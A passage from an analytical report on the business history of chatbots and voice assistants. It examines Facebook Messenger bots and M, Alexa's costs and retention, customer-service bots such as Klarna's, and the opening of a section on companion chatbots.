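The clothing retailer Everlane, one of Messenger's first partners, stopped using it in the same month. The company told customers "It was a good couple of years", but said it would stick to email. Reporters grouped this with the failure rate, though Everlane's reason for leaving seems to have been different. Businesses had been able to message customers through Messenger since 2015, a year before Facebook opened it to bots, and Dice reported that Everlane had been using it for notifications. Email could deliver those just as well, and almost every customer already had an email address.

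Spring, a shopping service, had a problem closer to the one in the dress example. Facebook had featured Spring's bot in its launch demonstration, where David Marcus, the head of Messenger, joked that people would spend more than they wanted. Digiday reported that customers found the bot hard to use and less personal than they expected. The 1-800-Flowers bot worked well but showed fewer options than a website might. For a time, it also shared message threads with human agents, and a company executive told The Information that bots selling flowers and people answering questions "kept stepping on one another".

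Marcus conceded in December 2016 that bots had not yet proved "good enough to basically replace traditional app interfaces and experiences", as Dice reported. Facebook had already begun changing the design in July 2016, when it introduced a permanent menu and suggested replies that people could tap. In 2017 it let developers hide the text box and offer an experience "without conversational capabilities", a phrase quoted in MarTech's *Facebook Messenger adds option for chatbots to avoid chatting*. WeChat had made much the same move towards menus several years earlier.

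### M and its human trainers

Facebook announced M in August 2015. M would book a restaurant, buy a plane ticket or argue with a cable company when a user asked in ordinary language. People did most of the work. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explains that software drafted a reply to each message, and a contractor approved the draft or wrote a better one. The software was supposed to learn from these corrections. Facebook also recorded every step the contractors, known as trainers, took to carry out a request, according to Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs*.

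Big Medium, a design studio that summarised an MIT Technology Review article on M, described a different arrangement, in which a person took over only when the software could not work out what the user wanted. This is cheaper than having a trainer check every reply, because better drafts then save writing time but not reading time. Facebook may have changed the procedure over time.

Very few people ever had access to M. It began with a few hundred users. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) put the test group at about 2,000 people, and a source in Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M* said it never went beyond "a couple thousand". Big Medium gave "a few thousand", and another account gives 10,000 by April 2017. The counts may differ because some include everyone Facebook invited and others only those with access at one time. Even 10,000 would have been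 fewer than one in 100,000 Messenger users.

Facebook could not have opened M to everyone just by hiring more trainers. At launch M had "a few dozen" trainers for those few hundred users, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. If that meant 36 trainers and 300 users, each trainer served about eight people. Marcus expected to employ thousands of trainers eventually. If Facebook had hired 5,000 and offered M to all 700 million people who then used Messenger, each trainer would have had 140,000 users, about 17,000 times as many as at launch. Even if only a tenth of those people had used M, the increase would have been about 1,700-fold. These estimates probably exaggerate the gap, since the first testers were curious and the first trainers were still learning, but not by enough to make hiring alone sufficient.

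Facebook was relying on the software to take over, and it badly underestimated how many examples the software would need. Its researchers first thought M would need tens of thousands of queries to learn to book a restaurant without help. That estimate later grew to "many millions", a person familiar with the planning told The Information. If 2,000 users each asked for a restaurant once a week, M would collect about 100,000 such requests a year. Collecting five million would take nearly half a century, or almost ten years with 10,000 users. More users would have supplied examples faster but also required more trainers.

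M was free and had few limits, so it also attracted awkward requests. Users had it draw pictures and send parrots to a rival newsroom, which did little to train the software for tasks like booking a table. By 2017, Laurent Landowski, whom Big Medium names as M's leader, was saying full automation might take three years, five, or "10 years or more".

Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018 and would not say how many trainers it had used or what the project had cost. It kept M Suggestions, which worked without human staff and offered prompts during ordinary chats, such as a button to share the user's location when a friend asked "Where are you?"

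### Language, task or discovery

In *Less chat, more info* (April 2017), Glaser attributed the doubts about bots to mistaken expectations, weak AI and low public awareness. Grover raised a fourth possibility, that conversation was the wrong way to do most of the bots' tasks.

Low awareness was a problem. Messenger had no built-in way to browse bots in their first year, so people had to know a bot's name to search for it, according to Digital Content Next. MarTech's *Facebook Messenger makes chatbots easier to find and use* reported that 78% of Americans did not know bots existed. Facebook added a section for finding them in spring 2017, and the number of bots kept rising, but Social Media Today still saw little use at the end of the year. The well-publicised Call of Duty bot had also reached a large audience in a day. Poor discovery can explain why few people tried bots, but it does little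 to explain why a shop like Spring disappointed the customers who did.

Weak language understanding put people off. MediaPost reported that in a December 2016 survey of about 500 Americans aged 18 to 34 for the shopping-technology company Retale, 55% of those who had used a chatbot named accuracy in understanding requests as the biggest challenge. If that had been the only problem, though, replacing typing with menus should have made the bots succeed. Syd Lawrence, who ran a bot-building company, told The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) that people preferred pressing buttons and that one customer's bot did almost "10,000 per cent better" than its mobile website at a common task, but he was selling such bots and did not say what the percentage measured. An analysis of Facebook bots in VentureBeat found that buttons and suggested replies together made up only about 42% of messages to bots in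 August, although some of those bots may have offered few buttons.

M comes closer to testing whether understanding requests is enough to make people use an assistant regularly, because humans interpreted what users asked for. According to Social Media Today, the journalist Casey Newton told Zuckerberg he had found only limited use for M, and Zuckerberg replied that other users had had a similar experience. This suggests that people might not use a bot regularly even if it understood every request. But the evidence is one conversation, and Facebook published no retention figures. M was also slower than a fully automatic assistant would have been, because users had to wait for a human to type.

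Grover's explanation fits the shopping bots best. A web page can show twenty dresses at once, with prices and sizes, and the customer can compare them without describing any. Language works better when a request is too specific for a menu, as in Lee's example of finding every route to a museum that involves 2,000 steps but takes no more than 35 minutes. The bots of 2016 could handle only simple, predictable requests, for which a good web page or app was usually quicker.

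## Alexa and the smart speaker, 2014 to 2026

Amazon put its voice assistant, Alexa, into a speaker called the Echo in 2014, and Google and others followed with similar speakers. A speaker in the kitchen had less competition than a Messenger bot, which had to compete with web pages on the same phone, because a cook with wet hands would rather speak than pick up a phone. Voicebot (2018), a trade publication about voice technology, found that 19.7% of American adults had access to a smart speaker by early 2018, up from less than 1%. Worldwide shipments grew from 6.5 million in 2016 to 166.2 million in 2020, according to figures in Tech Monitor, which put Amazon's share at 22%. This growth encouraged bold predictions, including one that half of all searches would soon be by voice.

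### Cheap speakers and later sales

Amazon did not expect to make much from the speakers themselves. A 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation by Dana Mattioli, reprinted by Kanebridge News as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, compared the plan to Gillette's practice of selling razors cheaply and profiting from the blades. Amazon generally sold Echos at or below the cost of making them, watched Google's prices constantly, and sometimes gave speakers away. "We don't have to make money when we sell you the device," Dave Limp, who ran the devices division, told the Journal in 2019.

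Amazon expected to make money later, when Echo owners ordered goods by voice, subscribed to its music service and perhaps bought home security through Alexa. Outside developers would write voice apps, called *skills*, to give people more reasons to talk to the speaker. The devices team did not have to say when this would produce a profit.

Amazon's loss on each speaker was fairly small. Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021) summarises internal Amazon documents that Bloomberg Businessweek obtained that year. They include a 2018 projection that Amazon would lose $5 per device in 2021 and make a $2 profit per device by 2028. Staff cost much more. Amazon projected fixed costs of $4.2 billion for Alexa in 2021, when more than 10,000 employees did work related to it.

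A rough calculation shows how much extra shopping the plan needed. Amazon's North American business made $8.7 billion in operating profit on $112.9 billion of sales, a margin of 7.7%, according to Amazon's third-quarter results (2026). At that margin, a household could make up a $5 loss with a single extra $65 of purchases. But if 100 million households used Alexa, the fixed costs came to $42 per household a year, and recovering them would take about $545 in extra purchases per household each year. The 7.7% margin is probably too high for 2021, although subscriptions and advertising can earn higher margins than goods. Selling more speakers would spread the fixed costs more thinly, which helps explain why Amazon cared so much about getting into homes.

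### How "downstream impact" justified the spending

Amazon justified the spending with an internal measure called *downstream impact*, which a team of its economists developed in 2011. It gave each product a value based on what customers spent elsewhere at Amazon after buying it. The measure worked fairly well for the Kindle e-reader, because people who buy a Kindle usually buy e-books for it. The connection between buying an Echo and later purchases, such as dog food, is much weaker.

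People who buy Amazon's Echo speaker are likely to be good Amazon customers already, so it is easy to credit the speaker with purchases they would have made anyway. Suppose a household spends $1,000 at Amazon in the year before it buys an Echo and $1,200 in the year after. Over the same period, similar households that don't buy one increase their spending from $1,000 to $1,170, because they too are getting used to shopping online. The Echo has added $30. A team that counted the whole increase would credit the Echo with $200. A team that compared Echo owners with the average customer, who might spend $600 a year, would credit it with $600, twenty times the real effect.

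The economists presumably tried to adjust for this, though Mattioli's article does not explain how. But former employees told the Journal that the devices team used the highest estimates in the range when it asked for money, and one former Echo employee called downstream impact "the golden thing that kept us all afloat". More than one team could also claim the same revenue. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's membership scheme, both device teams could take credit for part of the subscription.

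In a statement to GeekWire, Amazon defended looking at how its businesses "can help each other grow". A company can sensibly sell one product at a loss if it increases sales of another. But this depends on a good estimate of how much the product adds to customers' spending, and the team making the case for the Echo needed that estimate to be high. Forecasters outside Amazon could easily have taken its hiring as a sign that the speakers were covering their costs.

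### Skills lost their users, but Alexa kept most of its own

In January 2017 VoiceLabs, a start-up that supplied usage statistics to developers of voice apps, reported that a new user of an Alexa skill or a voice app on Google's assistant had only a 3% chance of being active in the second week. Phone apps kept 13% of their users after a week on Android and 11% on iOS, according to ETCentric's *Alexa, Google Assistant Beset by Zombie Apps, Low Retention*. Of Alexa's 7,000 or so skills, 69% had one customer review or none. A few skills still had more than 20% of their users in the second week, according to Fortune's *Amazon Echo and Google Home Face Hurdles in Voice App Retention*.

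Nearly five years later, Anand (2021) reported in *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* that, in some years, 15% to 25% of new Alexa users had stopped using it by the second week. The figures came from documents that Bloomberg Businessweek had obtained. The other 75% to 85% were still active, though most coverage treated the figures as bad news.

The two findings are compatible because people can abandon a skill and keep using Alexa. Someone who tries a quiz skill once but sets a kitchen timer every evening is lost to the quiz's developer but not to Amazon. The 3% figure was good evidence that skills were failing, but not that Alexa was. Yet most articles about the figure asked whether Alexa was a fad, according to Voicebot's *Voice App Retention Doubled In 9 Months According to VoiceLabs Data*. Speaker sales then accelerated, with 4.2 million sold worldwide in the second quarter of 2017.

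By September 2017 VoiceLabs had found second-week retention for voice apps was just above 6%. That was double the January figure, but the increase made little difference to the size of a skill's audience. The table applies the formula from the first section, *U* = *N* / (1 − *r*), to a product that gains 10,000 new users a week, assuming the second-week rate applies every week.

| Product | Active in week two | Settled weekly users |
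|---|---|---|
| Skill, January 2017 | 3% | 10,309 |
| Skill, September 2017 | 6% | 10,638 |
| iOS app | 11% | 11,236 |
| Android app | 13% | 11,494 |
| Alexa itself, in the weaker years | 75–85% | 40,000–66,667 |

Doubling a skill's retention from 3% to 6% adds only 329 users, or about 3%. The improvement would matter more if the people who returned were unusually loyal. If 90% of them came back each week after that, the skill would settle at 13,000 users with 3% retention and 16,000 with 6%. Even with 6% retention, more than 60% of its users in any week would be trying it for the first time.

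A skill like that needs constant publicity. VoiceLabs described one whose monthly users grew by 2,500% during a promotion in June 2017. A second promotion in July raised them by only 87%, and weekly users then slipped. MarTech's *By end of 2017 there will be more than 30 million* blamed the poor retention on most skills not being "particularly useful, interesting or entertaining", and also mentioned that good ones were hard to find. VoiceLabs' founder, Adam Marchick, credited the later improvement to marketing and to people growing more comfortable with voice assistants.

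Amazon objected to Bloomberg's report, saying that many of the figures in the documents were outdated or inaccurate, that Alexa use was growing, and that tens of millions of customers used it every day. Amazon also told Voicebot that the vast majority of people who registered a device were still active a month later and beyond.

Amazon's claim about the first month and the leaked figures can both be true. If users had kept leaving at 15% to 25% a week, only about a third to a half would have been left four weeks after starting. If the vast majority really were still active, most of the losses must have come in the first few days, after which the retention curve flattened. Knight, in *Amazon has a serious Alexa user retention issue*, suggested one reason for an early drop: many people receive the speakers as holiday gifts and may set one up only to please the giver. Amazon gave no number for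 its "vast majority", however, and the documents also contained a less flattering one. Only 56% of people who owned an Echo Dot, the cheapest Echo, used it in a given week, according to Trusted Reviews' *Alexa, have you peaked?*

### Music, timers and lights

Logs of voice commands are better evidence of use than surveys, because few people remember how often they asked for the weather. Bentley and colleagues found in 2018 that the median household gave 4.1 commands a day. Another team interviewed 19 users and analysed 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa devices and 65,499 from 88 Google Home devices. The most common uses were playing music, searching for information and controlling connected devices such as lights. People who share their logs with researchers may be keener users than most, but Amazon's own documents describe similar behaviour, with most owners using only three voice functions: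 playing music, setting timers and turning on lights.

According to one of the documents, new users found half of the features they would ever use within three hours of setting up the device. Amazon said this finding dated from 2016 and no longer held. The finding also does not show that people were unhappy. In *People quickly grow tired of Alexa, report claims*, a Tom's Guide reviewer said that Amazon's weekly emails about new features had never tempted him, but that he was still "extremely happy" with a speaker that played any music he named and turned off the lights when he was in bed. He had an Echo in most rooms and a few more in boxes, and all of them count towards the 500 million Alexa devices that Amazon and its partners had sold by 2024.

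Few of these uses earned Amazon anything. A household that gives 4.1 commands a day gives about 1,500 a year, so the $42 of fixed costs in the earlier example comes to nearly three cents per command. "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer," a former senior employee told the Journal.

Voice shopping was supposed to pay for the rest of Alexa, but it stayed rare. *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?* (Carpenter, 2022) cited a 2020 survey by eMarketer and Bizrate Insights in which 2% of respondents said they regularly used voice shopping tools and 63% had no interest in them. Amazon told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but would not say how often or how much they bought. Both claims could be true if most of those owners tried it only once or twice. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said voice shopping brought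 in no meaningful revenue.

Voice is a poor way to choose between products. The shopping bots on Messenger could send pictures of five dresses, while a speaker without a screen has to describe them one at a time, and the customer has to remember the first while listening to the fifth. Voice works better for reordering products such as coffee, but Amazon's website also makes that easy.

### More than $25 billion in losses

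Amazon lost more than $25 billion on devices between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents described in Kanebridge News. The loss was over $5 billion in 2018 and over $6 billion in 2019.

That total covers the whole devices business, which included not only Alexa but also Kindles, Fire TV sticks, Ring video doorbells and projects such as Astro, a household robot that cost over $1 billion to develop. Pixel Envy's *WSJ* pointed out that it is unclear how much of the loss came from Alexa devices. Kindle and Ring were profitable, so the other products together must have lost more than the total. Alexa's projected fixed costs of $4.2 billion for a single year suggest that it accounted for a large part of the loss.

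In 2022 Popular Science's *Alexa, why are you losing so much money?* repeated a Business Insider report that Alexa was on track to lose $10 billion that year, about twice the average annual loss for the entire devices business from 2017 to 2021. Losses may have grown, or the two reports may have covered different parts of the business. The $25 billion total for 2017 to 2021 is the safer figure because those years had already ended, while the $10 billion was a projection.

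Andy Jassy, who succeeded Jeff Bezos as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, often asked device teams to show how they would make a profit if downstream impact was not counted. Late in 2022 Amazon began cutting about 10,000 jobs, with the deepest cuts expected in devices. It also discontinued several products, including a fitness tracker and a video-calling device for children and their relatives. Amazon kept Alexa, and Jassy told its managers to find ways to make money from it.

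### Alexa+

The original Alexa answered simple questions and commands from a set of prepared responses that Amazon kept expanding, according to Fortune (2024). Alexa staff began testing ChatGPT within hours of its release in November 2022 and found that it sometimes wrote better code for controlling Alexa's features than Amazon's internal systems did. Amazon previewed a more conversational Alexa in September 2023 and planned to charge for a new version as early as July 2024, but some of the people building it had doubts. "The technology isn't there, but they have a deadline," one told the Journal.

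Alexa+, the version that Amazon eventually released, uses generative AI to hold a conversation and carry out tasks. The Japanese article *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) describes Amazon's demonstration of it in Tokyo on 28 October 2026. An Amazon manager asked about free weekends in July, what to pack for a mountain walk and which rainwear to buy, then told Alexa to put the second item in the shopping basket. Alexa did so, whereas a Messenger bot in 2016 could fail to understand a phrase like "the second one". The company's demonstration shows what Alexa+ can do, but not how reliably it does it in a noisy kitchen.

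In Japan, Alexa+ is free during an early-access period and will then cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra for Prime members. Hively (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Prime members could already use it free on Echo devices, tablets, the Alexa app and the web. Including Alexa+ with Prime gives it a large audience from the start, and Amazon does not have to find out how many of those people would pay for it separately, a question that had worried staff in 2024. But it also revives the problem with downstream impact, because to know what Alexa+ earns, Amazon has to estimate how many people join or stay in Prime because of Alexa.

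Amazon's usage figures are large but vague. In October 2026 Amazon (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and were talking to Alexa two to three times more, presumably than they had to the older Alexa. It did not define the experiences, say what period the count covered or publish retention figures. At the Tokyo event, Amazon said that its millions of Japanese customers had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years. If there were five million of them, each averaged five or six interactions a day, close to the rate for American households in the 2018 study. Two to three times that would be 10 to 18 a day. This would be a substantial change in behaviour, but conversations involve more turns than commands do, and some people may be repeating requests that Alexa got wrong.

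The "new experiences" may also include Alexa for Shopping, an assistant for customers of Amazon's store. More than 400 million people used it in the previous 12 months, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). That count includes anyone who tried it once. Jassy said that American customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. People have more reason to ask questions about a $900 television than about a $9 pack of batteries, so orders placed with its help would tend to be larger even if it never persuaded anyone to buy anything. Amazon could measure how much of the difference the assistant caused by giving it to a random subset of similar customers and comparing their orders with those of the rest.

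### Alexa on the four measures of success

Alexa has lasted twelve years, although its survival owes a lot to Amazon's wealth. Amazon lost an average of $5 billion a year on devices between 2017 and 2021. A start-up with the same product and losses would have closed long ago, but Amazon's operating profit was $28.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it earns $5 billion in about 16 days.

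Alexa also created a habit, and there were early signs of it. In a survey by NPR and Edison Research in late 2017, quoted by IAB (2018), 65% of people who owned a voice-assistant device said they wouldn't want to go back to life without it. The logs and Amazon's own retention data support these answers, though people can overstate how much they value their devices. Each task has little value, since saying "ten minutes" is only slightly easier than turning the dial on an oven timer, but people can use it every day and the request almost always works. A forecaster could reasonably have expected the habit to last, but had little reason to expect it to spread from timers to shopping.

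Alexa very probably did not cover its costs up to 2021. Whether it has done so since is unknown, because Amazon publishes profits only for North America, the rest of the world and its cloud-computing business, not for devices. Jassy's cuts may have reduced the losses. The prices of new speakers, such as $99.99 for the Echo Dot announced in October 2026, can't settle the question without figures for what the speakers cost to make.

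Alexa was a disappointment as a platform for outside developers. They wrote thousands of skills, but hardly any kept an audience. Amazon now seems more interested in doing the work itself. It has added more than 100 capabilities to Alexa for Shopping, and in September 2026 it blocked Muse, a rival assistant from Meta, from its store. Jassy says he expects Amazon to work with outside assistants eventually, but that Alexa for Shopping will be the main one people use to shop there. Alexa+ does connect to other companies' services. When someone asks it to book a table, as the manager in Tokyo did for a party of four, the restaurant may gain a customer, but Amazon keeps control of the conversation with that customer.

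## Customer-service bots

Amazon could afford to lose billions on Alexa, but most companies that pay for a chatbot expect it to save them money. Customer-service bots offered a way to do that, and companies kept buying them while enthusiasm for consumer chatbots rose and fell.

ActiveBuddy, the maker of SmarterChild, was early to sell customer-service bots. Under its later name, Colloquis, it supplied automated support agents to Comcast, Cingular Wireless, Cox Communications, Time Warner Cable and Vonage, according to Microsoft (2006). Hsu reports that the Comcast contract was lucrative, but that Comcast would not let ActiveBuddy reveal it, which made the bots harder to market. Colloquis had only 36 employees when Microsoft bought it in October 2006, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Acts Naturally*. Microsoft used the technology for Xbox support and offered it to other businesses as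 a way to "minimize support costs". Two years later, Microsoft (2008) was still adding features and advertising the product's ability to "deflect support calls", the industry's phrase for keeping customers from needing a person.

### What an automated contact saves

Most of the cost of a customer-service bot comes at the start, while human agents cost money for every minute they work. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) interviewed staff at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support desks for colleges and universities, for *Customer Service Operations*. BlackBeltHelp's clients pay a fixed sum to develop a chatbot, plus a little for maintenance, and the bot can take a virtually unlimited number of inquiries. Engineers train it on the most frequent questions first, much as Ask Jeeves's editors started with the common ones, but a support bot can leave the remaining questions to human agents.

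Suppose a company's customers report 100,000 problems a month, and its staff resolve them at $6 each, for a monthly total of $600,000. The company adds a bot for $50,000 a month, and every customer must try it first. The bot ends 60,000 conversations without involving staff, who handle the other 40,000 for $240,000. The monthly total is now $290,000, an apparent saving of $310,000.

If 30% of those 60,000 customers come back and reach a person because the bot's answer did not work, the extra 18,000 contacts cost $108,000 and reduce the saving to $202,000. The company could easily miss this, because the bot's statistics still show that it handled 60% of conversations, and the returning customers look like new demand unless someone links them to their earlier chats. Customers who give up altogether don't appear in the support budget. If 1,000 of them take their business elsewhere, and each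 would have brought in $100 of profit, the company loses another $100,000, about half of the remaining saving.

Leaving lost customers aside, the monthly saving is

saving = *s* × $600,000 − $50,000,

where *s* is the share of problems that the bot settles for good. Here *s* is 42%, and the bot breaks even at about 8%, or one problem in twelve. This helps explain why companies kept bots that their customers complained about. Even at the 30% success rate reported for Facebook's Messenger bots, a support bot would save this company $130,000 a month, provided the failures did not drive customers away or make the staff's work slower.

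### Contained and solved

A contact is *contained* if it ends without involving a human agent, and *solved* if the customer's problem is resolved. If a customer gives up on the chat and phones the next morning about the same problem, the chat still counts as contained even though it didn't solve the problem.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) compares a new support agent that the researchers built at T-Tech with the company's existing bot, which followed hand-written procedures. The new agent answered questions about a referral programme. In an eight-day test, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to one or the other, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

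| Measure | Existing bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The new agent was clearly better than the old bot. Fewer conversations reached staff, and repeat contacts fell. But more than a quarter of contacts still led to another contact within two days. If those repeat contacts were spread evenly over all conversations, about 57% of conversations ended without reaching staff or leading to a repeat contact, up from 42% with the old bot. Both figures are well below the headline rates, and both still count a customer who gave up as a success.

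The share of conversations needing a person fell by nearly half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but staff time per customer fell by only 30.4%. The conversations that still reached staff must therefore have taken about a third longer on average, presumably because the bot had handled the easy ones. A manager who cut staff in line with the closure rate would have cut too many.

### Software that advises the agent

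A company can also leave the conversation to its staff and have software suggest what to write. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied such a tool at a large American software company. The company's agents, most in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses in chats that averaged about 40 minutes. The tool used a version of OpenAI's GPT further trained on the company's past chats, with the best agents' conversations labeled. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could edit or ignore its suggestions. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions.

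The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because it had a limited budget and only two people running the training sessions. The economists could therefore compare how agents' work changed after they got the tool with how it changed over the same months for agents who didn't have it. Their data covered 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 received the tool.

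Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour, from a starting average of about two. The least skilled fifth, ranked by their earlier speed, success rate and customer ratings, solved 36% more per hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more per hour than before, and their success rate and ratings fell slightly. New agents gained the most. With the tool, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Faster training is valuable in an industry where an estimated 60% of agents leave each year. Across all agents, the share of chats that ended in a solution hardly changed from 82%.

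Managers decided when each agent got the tool, so they may have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. But a pilot in which the company chose 22 agents at random gave similar results, as did a comparison based on when whole teams started. The study covers one company and does not show what happened to employment or wages.

At the company in the earlier example, a 15% gain would cut the cost of each problem from $6 to about $5.20 and save nearly $80,000 a month, before paying for the tool. That is much less than the bot's $202,000, but every customer still reaches a person.

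Alibaba ran a randomised trial of a similar tool on its Chinese shopping site, Taobao. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool shortened chats and raised customer ratings, but customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days. The best-rated agents received lower ratings and more repeat contacts when they had the tool. Advice tools seem to speed up weaker agents more reliably than they improve the answers customers get.

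### Klarna's claims and its return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, became the best-known case of a firm using software to handle customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer-service chats. *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month* (FF News) reports that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human agents on customer satisfaction. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected its profit to improve by $40 million that year.

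The claim about 700 agents is plausible. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people handling one chat at a time. Service agents often handle three or four at once, which brings the number close to 700. The drop in repeat inquiries matters more because it reflects whether problems were solved, but some of it could be due to the assistant getting easier questions.

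In 2025 Klarna started hiring human agents again. Finextra called this an acknowledgement that people often still want to talk to a human, and other outlets reported that the experiment had failed. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, replied that the company was giving AI more customer-service work, as OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reported. Both accounts can be right, since a company can automate more simple questions while hiring people for difficult ones. That November Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said Klarna had "overpivoted on their AI strategy".

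Customer Experience Dive reported that by February 2026 Klarna was using the assistant for easy questions and presenting human help as a "VIP experience". It was recruiting some agents from its own customers, who could sign on for a while as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski said that AI would not fully replace human service and that nobody at Klarna had lost a job to the assistant, because the company had cut outsourced work and left some vacancies unfilled. CX Foundation (2026), which reported those remarks, noted that Klarna had deleted its 2024 press release. His statement about jobs conflicts with GPA's account, which mentions layoffs. Workers at an outsourcing firm could also lose their jobs without being on Klarna's payroll.

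Siemiatkowski still expected Klarna to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 as people left, according to Fortune (2026). About 20% leave each year. If Klarna hired nobody, it would fall below 2,000 within two years, so the plan allows for substantial hiring. Klarna kept using the bot but backed away from the idea that it could do almost without human agents.

### Ratings and staffing in 2025 and 2026

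The best evidence on how customers feel about such systems is another Alibaba experiment, from August 2024. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 service workers, some of whom supervised an AI system that handled standard questions by itself. Only about 6% of chats were simple enough for the system to take on. Of the 11,069 chats it took on, 35% ended without a person stepping in.

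Ratings for the qualifying chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, while customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within a week. When the AI finished a chat alone, it took about a third of the time a person would have, but customers rated the chat 0.86 points lower than a similar one with a human. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the AI's manner, since it seemed to solve their problems as often as humans did. The results were worst when a worker took over only after the software detected that the customer was frustrated. Those chats lasted 41% longer than comparable human ones and led to more repeat contacts, partly because the workers put less effort into them.

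Language models have improved a lot since 2024, and some companies now report that customers are happier with bots than with people. At Lunar, an online bank, 80% of customer sessions end without involving a human agent, its technology chief told the Swedish site Realtid. Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, reports that 70% of those sessions get the top rating, a higher share than when people answered everything. The comparison favors the bot because its score excludes the sessions it could not finish, while the human agents' score included the hard cases. T-Tech's test avoids that problem but compares a new bot with an old one, so it cannot show whether customers would have been happier with a person.

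Few companies have used these systems to make large staff cuts. In a survey of 321 customer-service leaders in autumn 2025, Gartner (2025) found that 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. In further results from the same survey, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% had made or were planning layoffs because of AI by early 2027, and that 63% were reducing staff gradually as people left. Accounts of companies reversing their cuts rely heavily on the example of Klarna and on forecasts, such as Gartner's prediction that half of the firms that blamed AI for job cuts would rehire by 2027.

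### Why companies kept buying

A company that pays for a support bot saves on its own support costs, so the bot does not need to earn money from subscriptions, advertisements or voice shopping. ActiveBuddy could not get SmarterChild's users to pay $10 a year, but Comcast had a support bill to reduce. The company also has an audience already, because customers contact it when a payment fails or a parcel is late.

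The task is also narrow. Most people who contact a shop want one of a few things, and the shop already has years of conversations showing how its staff dealt with these requests. Facebook's assistant M had to take requests of every kind, whereas T-Tech trained its agent on 4,270 past conversations about a single referral programme. The agent could also pass a conversation to a person when it could not handle it.

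Finally, a company can measure what the bot saves by giving it to a random half of customers and comparing staff hours, as T-Tech did. Amazon could only estimate what it earned from an Echo. Many companies track only containment (the share of conversations that never reach a human agent), which overstates the benefit. But a bot can save so much more than it costs that it is worth keeping even after correcting for this error.

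### Use that customers did not choose

People used Alexa and SmarterChild because they wanted to. A customer with a missing refund has to use whatever the company provides, and on Taobao that means talking to a chatbot before reaching a person. At least one of BlackBeltHelp's clients offered only a chatbot. In a Gartner survey, 91% of service leaders said senior management was pushing them to deploy AI, according to BizTechReports' *AI reshapes customer service strategy as leaders rethink staffing, skills and service* (2025). High use of support bots is therefore weak evidence that customers want them, though it is good evidence that companies do.

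Retention also means something different for support bots. People who keep returning to a product they chose probably value it, but a customer who returns to a support bot two days later is most likely back because it failed the first time. Forecasters should judge whether a support bot will last by whether the company renews the contract.

Customers may dislike bots partly because of how companies use them. In a survey by Dada and colleagues, people strongly disliked being transferred without explanation to the next agent and preferred a proper handover even if it meant a longer wait. Some customers would surely choose a bot that answers immediately in the middle of the night. A company could find out how many by offering a bot and a person with the same waiting time and counting how many customers choose each.

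Klarna is now trying to attract users who can choose whether to use its assistant. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that finds and buys products, as it announced in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). Nobody needs this assistant to get a refund, so the share of people who keep using it will be much better evidence of demand than the two-thirds of service chats that Klarna's first assistant handled.

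## Companion chatbots and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, one of the best-known companion chatbot services, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with about 12 million monthly users. Unlike customers returning to a support bot, people return to a companion chatbot because they like talking to it, and some stay for hours. The bankruptcy suggests that heavy, repeated use is not enough to make a conversational software business last.

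### How companion services work and earn money

People had also chatted with SmarterChild for fun, but its jokes were scripted. Microsoft designed Xiaoice, launched in China in 2014, to keep up a relationship with the user. The software estimated the user's mood and interests, gathered possible replies from past human conversations and from a text-generating program, and ranked them. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), who helped build it, measured success by the number of turns in a conversation, which averaged 23. They reported 660 million users in total since the launch. Chatting was free, and after Microsoft spun Xiaoice off as a separate company in 2020, the company turned to business customers for income.

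Replika, released in 2017, gives each user a single companion and charges for extras such as a romantic relationship. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters in 2023 that 250,000 of its 2 million users paid.

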